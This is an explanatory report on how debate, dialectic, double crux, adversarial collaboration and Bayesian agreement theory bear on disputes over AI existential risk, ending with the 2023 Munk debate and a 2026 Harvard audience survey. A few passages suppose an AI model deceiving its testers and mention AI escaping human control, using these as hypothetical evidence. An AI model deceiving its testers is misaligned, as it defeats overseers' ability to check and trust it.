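# Debate and dialectic as ways to resolve disagreement about AI risk

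## What debate and dialectic are, and why AI risk is hard to test

Debate and dialectic are two ways to work on a disagreement by talking. In a debate, such as a court case or an election broadcast, each side defends a fixed position and tries to win over a judge. The judge is whoever will form a belief from the exchange, which may be an audience, a panel, a reader or an AI model. In dialectic, which good research groups aim for, the parties examine the disagreement together without trying to win.

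People have used both debate and dialectic to address how likely advanced AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of comparable severity. Informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Since 2008 they have argued in blog exchanges, staged debates before voting audiences, joint forecasting projects and, in late 2026, open letters. Nobody can run an experiment to decide between the estimates, so resolving the disagreement depends heavily on how people argue.

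### Older senses of dialectic

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998), Socrates practised a dialectical method known as *elenchus*, Greek for "putting to the test" or "refutation". Someone with a reputation for wisdom stated a thesis as something he knew, and Socrates cross-examined him on it. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates describes two ways of answering a question. He would give an antagonistic philosopher his answer and challenge him to refute it, but with a friend he would be milder and build on premises the friend was willing to admit.

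In *Topics*, Aristotle gave the term "dialectic" a technical meaning. Dialectical reasoning starts from opinions accepted by everyone, the majority, or the most notable thinkers, whereas a demonstration starts from premises that are true and primary. Aristotle also distinguished arguing in competition from arguing in a spirit of inquiry. In a competition, he wrote, the questioner tries to appear to have an effect on the answerer, who tries to appear unaffected, but nobody had yet worked out any rules for inquiry. Aristotle held that partners in argument share a common aim and that anyone who hinders it is a bad partner. Contestants have no such aim, since no more than one of them can win.

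Hegel used the word "dialectic" differently. The opposing sides in his dialectic can be concepts rather than people, and each concept breaks down because it is one-sided and turns into its opposite. His verb for this, *aufheben*, means both to cancel and to preserve. In the standard example, pure Being has no content and so turns out to be no different from Nothing. The movement between them produces Becoming, which replaces both concepts but still depends on them. Textbooks often summarize this as thesis, antithesis and synthesis, but that pattern fits only some of Hegel's transitions and misses many others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel’s Dialectics* (2016).

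The rest of this report uses "dialectic" in the sense closest to Aristotle's spirit of inquiry. Unlike the Hegelian sense, it doesn't imply that the truth will combine the two sides, so one party may just be wrong.

### Debate as a game with three players

Why would anyone expect joint examination to work better than a contest? Worley (2019), in *Map and Territory Cross-Posts*, reprinted a short essay of late 2016, "Debate and Dialectic", which answers with a simple game. Two advocates, A and B, present information to a listener, C. A wins if C adopts A's belief, B wins if C adopts B's belief, and C wins if C ends up with a true belief. With 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and with beliefs that cannot both be true, the payoffs are these:

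| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C adopts A's belief, which is true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C adopts A's belief, which is false | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C adopts B's belief, which is true | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C adopts B's belief, which is false | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C adopts neither | 0 | 0 | 1 if C finds the truth elsewhere, otherwise 0 |

A gets the same payoff in the first two rows, although in the second C ends up with a false belief. Only C's payoff depends on the truth. Suppose that A's belief is false and B's is true, that A knows this, and that C will end up siding with one of them. If a candid presentation by A would persuade C one time in ten and a selective one four times in ten, being selective raises A's expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers C's by the same amount, from 0.9 to 0.6.

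The model does not require advocates to lie. Worley points out that they rarely know how true their beliefs are, and argues that the game pushes them into motivated reasoning, where they look for plausible support for a conclusion they have already reached. Worley also calls the contest zero-sum if C's payoff is ignored, which is slightly too strong because both advocates can lose, though at most one can win.

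The table leaves out B's reply. B gains by exposing A's selective account, and if C can follow the exposure, being selective may hurt A's case more than it helps. This is the traditional argument for adversarial courts, and theorists have worked out formal conditions under which rival advocates lead a judge to the truth. The outcome seems to depend heavily on what C can check. For example, C could catch an advocate misquoting a public document, but not one misjudging the distant future.

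In dialectic, as Worley describes it, people share a single payoff instead of having separate ones. That payoff is getting nearer the truth. Worley concedes that this arrangement is unstable. People gain prestige by persuading others of a belief, so someone in a joint inquiry can defect a little, pushing their own view for the credit while still mostly seeking the truth. The others notice and do the same, and soon they are all debating again. In terms of the table, even a small private reward for being the one who was right brings back the separate payoff columns for A and B. Worley concludes that people will have to go on debating, and that the practical task is to find ways of debating that serve the truth better.

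### What debate has going for it

Elliot Temple, a writer who builds on Karl Popper's philosophy of knowledge, defends debate because it requires less of its participants. Its goal is narrow in that two people hold contradictory beliefs, at least one of them is wrong, and they want to know which. They can pursue that goal without first sharing their whole picture of the world or agreeing on all their terms, and even without much good will. Debate is also usually shorter, so a person can debate many more opponents, including very different ones. Tsipursky (2016), who advocates the joint approach in *Collaborative Truth-Seeking*, grants that it takes more time and effort than debate and suits people who already share goals and trust. Tsipursky also warns that a community that used it for everything might become too careful of feelings to discuss important matters candidly.

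Temple also argues that a public intellectual who collaborates with congenial people and refuses all debates can stay wrong for a whole career. Accepting debates lets critics challenge such errors, whatever the critics' credentials or status. This matters for AI risk because disagreements are often between people in different professional and social circles, who have little reason to start a joint project.

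Temple admits that the nastiness of real debates is not accidental and that unstructured debates often do harm. As a remedy, Temple favours written exchange over several days, with exact quotations and time to think. Temple's defence of debate also assumes that a good argument either decisively refutes an idea or fails to. This assumption fits AI risk badly because most people in the dispute hold probabilities. A person who says 1% and a person who says 20% may not find any one statement that the first affirms and the second denies.

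People who disagree about AI risk may not mean the same thing by the same words. Sabien's *Double Crux* retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. When Kent asked what probability they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

### Cruxes, double cruxes and joint tests

Several methods are meant to keep the focus of a debate while removing the incentive to hide weak points. The simplest starts with a crux, a claim that would change a person's mind about the main question if they changed their mind about the claim. In Sabien's example, someone supports school dress codes because they think the codes reduce distraction and soften class divisions among pupils. Good evidence that dress codes do neither might end that person's support or reveal reasons they had not stated. Either way, the conversation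 has moved from whether schools should have dress codes to whether the codes reduce distraction and whether they soften class divisions, which a researcher could study.

A person who is arguing to win has good reason to hide this structure. Sabien describes burying the one reason that matters in a list of eleven, so that the opponent wastes effort on the other ten. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) presents a strategy for mutual understanding in which both people instead reveal the reasons that matter, and look for a single claim that is a crux for each of them and about which they disagree. For example, someone who favours school uniforms and someone who opposes them might agree that schools should have uniforms if they prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. The method counts that agreement as success, even if the two still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying.

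The procedure starts with defining terms and finding specific test cases. Each person then lists their own cruxes, and the two compare lists. Before accepting a candidate, they both imagine it settled each way and check whether their opinion would really change. Often they have to look for a further crux beneath the first candidate, and they repeat this until they reach something they can look up or test.

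The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, developed and taught double crux. Sabien acknowledges that the method rests on informal theories and that nobody had formally studied it. One reader of Sabien's text reported that two people who knew no medicine tried to use it to settle whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, and looked for the answer in their own beliefs when they should have consulted a textbook. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander was more dismissive of a related idea, software that maps an argument into premises and conclusions. Alexander had seen a dozen projects to improve debate fail, and held that real disputes almost never have a structure that can be mapped.

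Adversarial collaboration goes further by binding opponents to a joint project, in which they agree in advance on questions or tests that bear on their dispute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term and, in *Adversarial Collaboration* (2022), gave a small example from his own work. He had claimed that people regret things they did more than things they failed to do. Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they had not done. Kahneman replied that this sort of regret is wistful, almost pleasant, and never intense. Their joint experiment showed that it is mostly wistful but can be intense, so by Kahneman's account everyone had been wrong.

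*Bioethics and the value of disagreement* breaks the method into four steps: the opponents identify exactly where they differ, agree on what evidence would resolve it, gather that evidence together, and publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right. The second step is the weakest. Kahneman recalled a series of experiments with Anne Treisman, his wife and fellow psychologist, in which she would agree beforehand that a certain result would contradict her theory. The result came out as he had predicted, but within minutes she had an explanation for why it fitted her view. When she designed a test of his theory, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit" and came to expect that even successful collaborations would change few minds.

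Other participants in adversarial collaborations report something similar. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. The most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem, with no clear winner, and scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. These results are probably too positive, because nobody who had quit a collaboration replied.

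### Why nobody can simply test AI risk

Kahneman and Treisman could run experiments, but no comparable experiment is available for the main question about AI. No AI system far above human ability has existed, so there are no past cases to show how often such systems cause disaster. People instead compare AI with earlier technologies, or with what happened to other species when humans arrived. Each comparison suggests a different prior, which is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a given piece of evidence. Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to record it.

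Forecasts about AI risk can also take decades to test, and even then the outcome may not settle the disagreement. Suppose one person puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 50%. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, the evidence favours the first person by a factor of only about two, because they gave that outcome a probability of 99% and the second person gave it 50%. An observer who began evenly split between them would be about two-thirds confident in the first after more than seventy years. A catastrophe would favour the second person by fifty to one, which is nearly decisive, but there might be nobody left to use that evidence, or no way to undo the damage. Precautions also make the absence of a catastrophe harder to interpret. If governments act on a warning and nothing terrible follows, the person who gave the warning can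 credit the precautions, and the sceptic can say that there was never much danger.

So the two sides need earlier evidence, but they tend to disagree about what it means. Suppose an AI model deceives its testers in a laboratory. A worried observer sees an early form of behaviour that could one day be fatal, while a relaxed one sees a fault that testers caught and engineers can fix. They have the same facts but disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the incident is if the danger is real than if it is not.

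This makes Worley's problem worse. A and B get their reward as soon as C decides, while C may wait decades to find out whether the belief was true, so neither advocate needs to fear being proved wrong soon. *Better debates*, an essay that offers its own proposals as armchair speculation, recommends testing improved formats first on topics with plenty of real-world data, such as whether a food supplement works, and moving to AI policy only after the formats have proved useful.

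Some parts of the AI question can be tested within a few years, such as how fast models improve at a given kind of work or whether a particular training method produces deception. Such a test bears on the larger dispute only if its result is a crux for someone. Two people could both forecast the result correctly and still disagree just as much about what will happen by 2100.

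## What theory predicts for rival advocates and for honest reasoners

In Worley's game, A's gain from a selective account depends on what B can expose and what the judge can check. Economists model this situation as a persuasion game, in which an advocate knows facts that the judge does not and cares only about what the judge decides. The advocate can hide a fact but cannot forge one, because the judge can verify anything the advocate discloses. For example, a lawyer who holds three letters can show all, some or none of them, but cannot forge a fourth.

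### When hiding evidence fails

Suppose a judge starts at even odds on A's claim, and three letters provide evidence about it. Each letter either triples the odds that the claim is true or cuts them to a third. Two favour A and one favours B, so a judge who read all three would reach odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

If only A speaks, A shows the two helpful letters. A credulous judge considers only those two and ends up at 9 to 1, or 90%. A sophisticated judge knows that A holds three letters and would have shown the third if it had helped. This judge infers that the third letter favours B and arrives at 75% without reading it.

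| | Only A speaks | Only B speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous judge | 90% | 25% | 75% |
| Sophisticated judge | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this happens in general. Competition between advocates may be unnecessary if the judge is sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what the advocates want. If the judge lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough to reveal all the relevant facts, but it can be when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, as in the last column of the table. Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition as a requirement that some advocate must want the truth known, whatever it is. In the example, B wants the third letter known because without it the judge would lean too far towards A.

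The sophisticated judge's inference also fails easily. If A might have only two letters, a missing third letter may mean nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium when the judge is unsure how much an advocate knows. Adding advocates doesn't reliably fix this. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, a judge can be worse off with more advocates when disclosing evidence is burdensome, because each may disclose less if others are disclosing too.

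### Who should have to prove the case

In an adversarial procedure, the parties make their cases to an arbitrator, while in an inquisitorial one, the arbitrator investigates and decides alone. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even assuming that the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. This is because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one party and learn from that party's failure to meet it.

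Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the claimant finds proof 90% of the time, and if it is false, the respondent finds disproof 30% of the time. When neither produces anything, the claim is probably false, because this happens 10% of the time if the claim is true and 70% of the time if it is false. An arbitrator who rejects unproven claims is wrong in only 5% of all cases. Now suppose the arbitrator investigates alone and finds the answer 60% of the time, which is the average of the parties' rates. A failed search is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the arbitrator has to guess in the other 40% of cases and gets half of them wrong, or 20% of all cases.

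In this simplified case, the advantage disappears if both parties have a 60% success rate, because silence is then not evidence for either side. The advantage grows as one party becomes better informed, which fits the explanation in Shin's 1996 working paper that improving a party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's does not.

In disputes over AI risk, some sceptics put the burden of proof on those who predict catastrophe, while some worried people want developers to prove that their systems are safe. By Shin's reasoning, the absence of proof should count against whichever side would probably have found proof by now if it were right. It's hard to say which side that is. If each side would have had only a 5% chance of finding decisive proof, the absence of proof is 95% likely whichever side is right, so it tells us almost nothing. Who should take precautions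 in the meantime is a separate question, because it also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Other models are less favourable to adversarial procedure. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) assumes that an adversarial judge compares each side's most favourable evidence, while a neutral investigator averages a sample. The parties are better informed but the investigator is unbiased, so neither procedure is better in every case.

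### Why two paid advocates may find more than one neutral investigator

The three letters already existed, but in most disputes somebody has to look for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why it can make sense to hire two partisans to do this. As Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) summarize the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*, evidence is harder to verify than decisions, so an employer often can't write a contract that pays for good evidence and has to pay according to the decision instead.

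Suppose an organization can adopt policy A, policy B or neither. It adopts a policy only if it has evidence for that policy and none for the other. A search for evidence on either side costs $1,000 in effort and succeeds 60% of the time. The organization offers a single investigator a bonus if it adopts either policy. An investigator who searches only on A's side gets the bonus 60% of the time. Searching on B's side as well lowers that to 48%, because two successful searches cancel out, so no bonus is large enough to make the second search worthwhile. Paying the investigator when nothing changes doesn't help either, since that rewards not searching at all.

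With two advocates, each gets a bonus only if their own policy wins, which requires them to find evidence and the other advocate to find none. This happens 24% of the time for each advocate, so a bonus of about $4,170 just covers the cost of a search on average, and both advocates search. If the organization could pay for each piece of evidence directly, a single investigator would do just as well. One drawback of using two advocates, which this example leaves out, is that either may find evidence for the other side and has a strong incentive to hide it.

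The argument gives some support to public debates about AI risk, where the reward is winning over the audience and each side has a reason to look for evidence that the other would not. But one side may find evidence easier to gather. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, modelled two adversaries who pay to gather public information. As one adversary's costs rise, it gathers less and the other gathers more. Their laboratory participants behaved much as the model predicted, though they made mistakes about 15% of the time. Such an imbalance seems likely in debates about AI risk, because an AI company can test its own unreleased models far more easily than an outside critic can.

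Unlike hired advocates, most people who argue about AI risk believe what they are saying. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, modelled an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. A larger difference of opinion makes the adviser work harder to find evidence but reveal less of it. If this carries over to AI risk, committed believers on either side are well suited to looking for evidence, but someone else should check what they leave out.

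### Where AI risk departs from a persuasion game

A judge can verify some of the evidence about AI, such as whether a published experiment took place or a company made a promise, but not the forecasts at the centre of the dispute. Critch and Krueger (2020), who take the danger seriously, acknowledged in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that thinking about future global catastrophes from AI "involves a great deal of speculation". Advocates can't forge an experiment, but they can exaggerate or play down its implications with little risk of being caught. The results on disclosure therefore apply only to the claims a judge can verify. Computer scientists have tried to extend the range of such claims with theories of how AI debaters might lead a weak judge to a step the judge can check.

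Some verifiable evidence is also private. Outsiders don't know exactly which tests an AI company has run, so they can't tell whether its silence means bad results or no results, just as the judge can't tell whether a letter is missing.

The standard contest also assumes that the advocates' interests conflict over everything that matters. This assumption holds when there are only two possible answers, and it can hold when the answers lie on a single scale. If the judge overestimates the danger, the optimist wants to correct the estimate, and if the judge underestimates it, the pessimist does. But views about AI differ in more than one way. Suppose one debater argues that AI will soon transform the world for the better, and the other that it will soon destroy it. Neither gains from showing that progress is about to stall, so if the judge believes too readily in rapid progress, both may leave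 that belief unchallenged. A third debater would help only if they wanted to challenge it.

### Why honest reasoners should agree

The theory of dialectic starts from more demanding assumptions. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who have the same prior but have seen different evidence. Each has a posterior, the probability they give a claim after taking their evidence into account. Aumann proved that if their posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal.

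Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. In a passage on Econlib, Cowen and Hanson say that having a common prior means that two people would believe the same thing if they had the same information. They add that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

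To see why, suppose it is common knowledge between Ann and Bob that Ann's posterior is 40%. Their common knowledge leaves open a set of possibilities. Ann's private evidence may narrow this set to one of several parts, but her posterior must be 40% in every part, or it would not be common knowledge. The probability across the whole set is an average over those parts, so it is also 40%. If Bob's posterior is common knowledge too, the same reasoning shows that it equals the probability across the whole set. Because he and Ann share a prior, that probability is the same for both of them, so Bob's posterior must also be 40%.

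Aumann's theorem describes where honest reasoners end up, but not the conversation that gets them there. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described one in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). Two people with a common prior and a finite number of possible pieces of evidence take turns announcing their current estimates, and each revises after hearing the other. They always agree after finitely many turns.

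Aumann gave an abstract example that can be restated with cards. Someone draws a card at random from four cards numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. They are both estimating the probability that the card is a 1 or a 4, and it is in fact the 1.

| Turn | Estimate | What the listener learns |
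|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann | 50% | Nothing, because she would say 50% for a low or a high card |
| 2. Bob | 33% | The card is not the 4, or he would have said 100% |
| 3. Ann | 50% | The card is low, or she would now know it was the 3 and say 0% |
| 4. Bob | 50% | They agree |

Repeating an estimate can change the other person's mind, even if it looks like stubbornness. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that any finite list of alternating estimates could be the start of a rational conversation, unless somebody claims complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. They compare this to some of Plato's dialogues, where an interlocutor of Socrates such as Protagoras may move away from the right answer before returning to it. So if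 two people exchange views on AI risk and neither changes their estimate, we can't prove from the transcript that either is irrational.

Two honest reasoners can also agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob each see a different coin toss and estimate the chance that the two results match. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately, but they would know the answer if they shared their results. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that agreement does bring accuracy if, roughly, the two people's pieces of information are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less once the other is known. The coin tosses don't meet this condition because each result is useless without the other. Knowledge about AI risk may be similar if, for instance, one person knows how training shapes a model's aims and another knows how companies behave under competition. In that case,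 they would need to exchange reasons as well as percentages.

### How much talk agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two honest people with a common prior can agree without an impractically long conversation, although Aaronson had expected the opposite before working it out. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages, where ε is the largest gap between estimates that still counts as agreement and δ is the acceptable chance of failing to reach it. For example, they need at most 64 messages to get within 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 75%. This limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

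This is because each message improves somebody's estimate while they disagree. Aaronson measures this with the average of the squared estimates, which rises by more than δε² with every message until they agree. This average can't exceed 1, so the process must stop within 1/(δε²) messages. People can also send messages that amount to "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers, though the constant in the formula is then larger.

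This holds for estimates of a quantity, and other conversations may be less efficient. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies two agents who tell each other which action seems best instead of giving probabilities. Their exchange can be arbitrarily long, even when a better-designed conversation would be short. The reasoning also takes a lot of computation. Aaronson gave a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate these perfect reasoners, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, which is already 4,096 when ε is one quarter, and he did not consider it practical.

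Still, the result makes lack of time a poor explanation for disagreements that have lasted nearly two decades, at least among people who meet the theorem's other conditions. Aaronson also showed how far ordinary arguments are from meeting those conditions. In his example, Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies with 90%. If they share a prior and trust each other, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, which people in real disagreements rarely expect.

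Some of this disagreement comes from doubts about honest reporting. Aumann assumed that people state their posteriors and trust each other to do so. Someone who runs an AI company may have reasons to sound calm in public, and someone who raises money to prevent AI disasters may have reasons to sound alarmed. Even if both are sincere, a listener who suspects them of slanting their estimates will not fully update on what they say. Aumann also noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. A private conversation with a trusted colleague reduces these problems, but it does not give the two people a common prior.

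### When people start from different priors

The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people should have different probabilities only if they have different information. Aumann observed that his agreement theorem could count as evidence against this view, since people who respect one another do disagree. Aaronson concluded that the main reason the theory doesn't match real life is its assumption that people start with a common prior. Sunday school lessons, for instance, to some extent give five-year-olds their prior over religions, rather than evidence for updating a shared one.

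Robin Hanson, an economist who has also debated AI risk at length, defends something close to the common prior. He argues that people should consider how they got their priors. If Alice could as easily have been born with Bob's prior, she has no obvious reason to favour her own. Aaronson replied that working out what one would believe with someone else's prior is very different from believing it. Hanson's argument seems a good reason to be less confident in a prior that comes from upbringing or temperament, though it doesn't settle which prior Alice should adopt instead.

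The effect of different priors is easy to calculate. Take two people who put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and 0.12%, the medians of the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Now suppose they both see a piece of evidence that points towards catastrophe and agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 10. Bayes's rule is simplest with odds:

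new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The worried person starts at odds of 0.25 and moves to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%. The sceptic starts at about 0.0012 and moves to 0.012, or about 1.2%. The worried person's odds were about 208 times the sceptic's before the evidence, and they still are, because both sets of odds grew by the same factor. More evidence of the same strength gives these results, provided each piece is independent of the others:

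| Pieces of evidence | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 2 | 96% | 11% | 85 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |

Both people are reasoning perfectly and agree about every piece of evidence, but for a while they look further apart than when they started. The sceptic doesn't reach the worried person's original 20% until the combined likelihood ratio is about 208, and by then the worried person is at 98%. Enough shared evidence does bring them close together, but with AI risk they may not get several strong, independent pieces of evidence in time.

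They may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose the worried person gives the model's deception of its testers a ratio of 10 and the sceptic gives it one half. The worried person still rises to 71%, but the sceptic falls to 0.06%, and the ratio between their odds grows from 208 to about 4,200. Economists have proved that people who are uncertain how to interpret a series of signals may never agree, even if they all see the same infinite series.

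Different priors also affect what people expect from a test. Suppose a test comes back positive half the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it is not. The worried person expects it to raise the sceptic's estimate, on average, from 0.12% to 0.22%. The sceptic expects it to lower the worried person's estimate, on average, from 20% to just under 15%. Each expects the test to bring the other closer to their own view, so they may both want to run it.

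In practice, people's priors about AI are partly conclusions from earlier evidence, such as how often confident predictions of disaster have failed. The two can reduce the factor of 208 by talking, to the extent that it comes from evidence only one of them has considered. They have to go through their reasons to find out how much of it does, and exchanging more percentages won't reduce the rest.

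## Public events with a vote before and after: Toronto 2023 and Harvard 2026

At some public events, the organisers poll the audience before and after the speakers' arguments, which gives some record of whether anyone changed their mind. Two such events dealt with existential catastrophe from AI. The audience was slightly less worried after a formal debate between four scientists in Toronto in June 2023, and more worried after a talk and conversation at Harvard University in March 2026.

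### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates are a Toronto series, running since 2008, in which well-known speakers argue over a motion before a paying audience. The audience votes at the start and again at the end. The side that gains votes wins, even if most people still disagree with it.

The motion at the Toronto debate on 22 June 2023 was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* records that the event sold out Roy Thomson Hall. Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine learning researcher at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, of the Mila institute in Montreal, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award for their work on machine learning, so listeners couldn't settle the question by siding with the more eminent expert.

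Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk), wrote that each debater gave a six-minute opening statement and a brief rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. In the opening vote, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. When polled, 92% said the debate might change their minds, which the moderator called a possible record for the series.

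The voting system apparently failed at the end, so the organisers had to collect the final votes by email. This may be why several results have circulated. Von Wendt saw 61% for and 39% against at the end of the video, which would be a shift of six points. The organisers later posted 64% for and 36% against. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported that the side against the motion had gained 4%, but Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organisers' event page, now gives the swing as 3%. Rounding could explain the difference. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.5%, for example, the drop of 3.9 points would round to 4, but the rounded percentages, 67 and 64, would differ by 3.

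The official tally is 67–33 before and 64–36 after, and LeCun and Mitchell won. The three-point shift was small for the series, whose other debates have a median shift of six points. It may not reflect any change of opinion, because nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the email. If 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents had replied, the result would have been 64–36 without anyone changing their mind. Von Wendt counted raised hands among the people visible behind the stage and found almost a tie, so the real shift may instead have been larger than the official one.

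### What the debaters disagreed about

The motion didn't specify a probability or a date. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary, quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun as calling the risk negligible. A listener who put the risk at 1% could agree with Tegmark and perhaps with LeCun.

The two opponents of the motion also disagreed with each other. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark and admitted to being heavily biased, summarized the four positions roughly like this:

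| Question | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI far above human ability arrive in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes, though important parts are missing | No |
| Could AI escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe? | Yes | Yes | No, because people won't build AI that isn't safe | No, because AI will stay below human ability for a long time |
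| Could malicious people use AI to cause one? | Yes | Yes | No, because good people will have better AI | No, because AI won't make existing threats much worse |

A vote against the motion could therefore mean that the voter expected powerful AI to arrive and engineers to control it, or that the voter didn't expect it any time soon. Someone who held the first view might change their mind on seeing a powerful AI system that engineers couldn't control, while someone who held the second would be surprised that such a system had arrived at all.

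Von Wendt's first version of the table also gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to correct this, explaining that the figure was the probability of AI above human ability being built, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Even an attentive listener on Bengio's side had confused the probability of powerful AI with the probability of a catastrophe.

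Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, identified five ways in which the sides talked past each other. One was whether to count the efforts people will make to prevent a disaster. LeCun saw no existential threat because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires, which rarely spread through a modern city. An outsider may conclude that the danger is small, but the fire chief thinks about it constantly in order to keep it small. Bengio made much the same point on stage when he told LeCun that anyone who proposes solutions to a safety problem must believe the problem exists. Byrnes thought this difference caused only a little of the confusion, but because of it, two people with identical forecasts could vote differently.

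All four debaters and the moderator also drifted into arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would lead to it. The motion covered neither question. Byrnes remarks that if astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He also criticizes his own side most on this part of the debate, particularly Bengio for nearly conceding that people should worry only if such AI was less than 20 years away.

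The debaters also kept moving from whether AI is dangerous to what governments should do about it, apparently without noticing. Byrnes's opinions show that these are separate questions. He considered the risk very large but weakly opposed a recently proposed ban on large training runs. A listener who dislikes regulation and hears the motion as a call for it may vote no without having formed any view of the danger.

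Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes objected that this assumes the motion is false. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years, as Byrnes believes, the risk deserves attention however serious other problems are. It deserves none if the chance is minute. Mitchell's argument may be reasonable as a view on how to divide limited attention, but it doesn't help a listener judge which of those probabilities is right.

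Byrnes's remaining complaint was that both sides made substantive arguments in a tone that also conveyed which people and causes deserved respect. Byrnes thought this was probably a good way to win a debate but a bad way to get at the truth. Worley's game creates the same incentive to put winning ahead of the truth.

Byrnes then guessed at the cruxes behind these disagreements. With LeCun, the main one was the technical question of whether LeCun's rough design for a human-level AI would keep it subservient, as LeCun thought, or produce an AI that pursued its own interests, as Byrnes thought. If LeCun came to doubt the design, his claim that good people's AI would stop bad people's AI would also weaken, since there might be no good AI. With Mitchell, one possible crux was whether anybody can be 99% sure that human-level AI is more than 30 years away. These are one person's guesses about what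 would change other people's minds, so they aren't double cruxes, though they are more specific than anything the audience voted on.

*Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a better motion would have been "We should slow down AI capabilities research for the sake of humanity". That would have made the policy question explicit but the vote less informative about the danger. Someone with Byrnes's opinions might well have voted for the original motion and against this one.

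### The Harvard survey

At Harvard, the audience gave probabilities instead of voting for or against a motion. The event, on 11 March 2026, was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes and then talked for about 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised counterarguments that colleagues and people in AI safety had given him beforehand. One was that large language models learn from human data and so may be better able to interpret human goals. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

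Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked respondents how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This wording removes some of the confusion over LeCun's position because respondents didn't have to guess what governments would do, though they still had to estimate how well the companies would solve the problem themselves.

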